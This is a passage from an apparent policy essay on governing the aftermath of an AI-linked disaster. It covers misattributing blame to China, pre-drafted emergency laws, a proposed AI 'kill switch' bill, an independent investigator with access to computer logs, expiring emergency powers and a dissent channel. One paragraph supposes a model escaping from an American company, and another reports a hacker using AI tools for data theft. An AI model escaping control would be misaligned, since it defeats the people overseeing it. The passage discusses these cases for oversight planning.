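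People who doubted China's guilt would suffer for it, and so would people who proposed a joint agreement with China to slow AI development, even if they had proposed it for years. Chinese Americans could face abuse, as Asian Americans did in 2020. Congress would probably pay for faster military work on AI, and safety tests that delayed it would be hard to defend. Tan's race would speed up most in this situation, because Americans would be surer than ever that they should win it.

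The evidence may not fit any one of these accounts. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data. A politician could have presented this as a Chinese attack, a crime made possible by downloadable models or a failure by an American company, and each version would have been partly true.

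The first explanation would also be hard to correct. If officials blamed China on the second day and computer logs pointed to an American company on the ninth, the navy might already be moving towards Taiwan. Officials who had urged that response would have a reason to doubt the logs.

### Laws written before the disaster

The Superfund law and the Montreal Protocol both show the value of having a proposal ready. A legislature that drafts an emergency AI law before a disaster can hold hearings, invite critics and find mistakes, while one that starts afterward may have only days.

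But whoever drafts a ready-made law gains a great deal of influence, and the companies already know this. Such a law may also address the wrong problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require a way to shut down advanced AI systems. Curi reports that such a "kill switch" has support in both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. A kill switch might help if a model had escaped from an American company and all the copies were on computers the company could reach. It would do little about a criminal's downloaded copy or a Chinese military system.

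A better draft would have a separate part for each possible cause. Measures that help whatever the cause, such as protecting the grid and preserving computer logs, could start immediately. Limits on training, restrictions on open models and military action would each have to wait for evidence that supported it. Panicked legislators could still ignore those conditions, but they would have to do so openly.

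### An investigator with access to the logs

The Uber crash in Tempe showed the value of an independent investigator such as the NTSB. A similar agency for AI would need the power to demand logs, enough technical staff to understand them and clearance to see intelligence about foreign attackers. Both the agency and a duty to keep those logs would have to exist before the disaster.

Speed is the main difficulty. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its findings on an accident involving one car, while Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of September 11. An investigator could publish short interim reports that list what is known, what is still in doubt and when the next report will come. Such reports might have helped in Spain, where ministers had to choose between naming a culprit and appearing to know nothing.

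Independence would also be difficult. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercises observed that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. Experts from the company under suspicion would want to protect it, and experts from its rivals might want to harm it. The agency could use both, as long as its own staff made the final judgement and published any disagreement.

### Emergency powers that run out

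The 2001 authorisation of force had no end date, but Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will change their minds, though. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006.

An expiry date can still help if people learn something new before it arrives. The government had used one of the remaining provisions to justify the bulk collection of phone records that Snowden revealed. The provision was due to expire in 2015, and Congress replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, supporters of the programme could have avoided a vote.

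Congress could set an emergency AI law to expire a few months after the investigator's final report was due, so that legislators would have to vote again after seeing the evidence. But a useful safety rule might then lapse because the public had lost interest or companies had lobbied against it. Congress could reduce that risk by having the most drastic powers, such as seizing data centres or banning whole types of model, expire sooner than ordinary testing requirements.

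### Protecting people who disagree

Since 1971 American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Department rules forbid punishing people for using it. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Kabul fell the next month, so the warning was accurate, but the channel did not guarantee that leaders would act on it in time.

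An equivalent for AI would let employees of companies, power utilities and government agencies take evidence to the investigator without breaking a confidentiality agreement. It should protect people who think officials are exaggerating AI's role as well as those who think officials are hiding it. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and a leak could reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. Managers might also send critics to this channel to keep them quiet. A fixed deadline for a reply, and a right to go to a congressional committee if none came, would make that harder.

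Exercises could test such a channel with little effort. The organisers could secretly give one player a log that contradicts the official explanation, and see whether that player speaks up and whether anyone listens.
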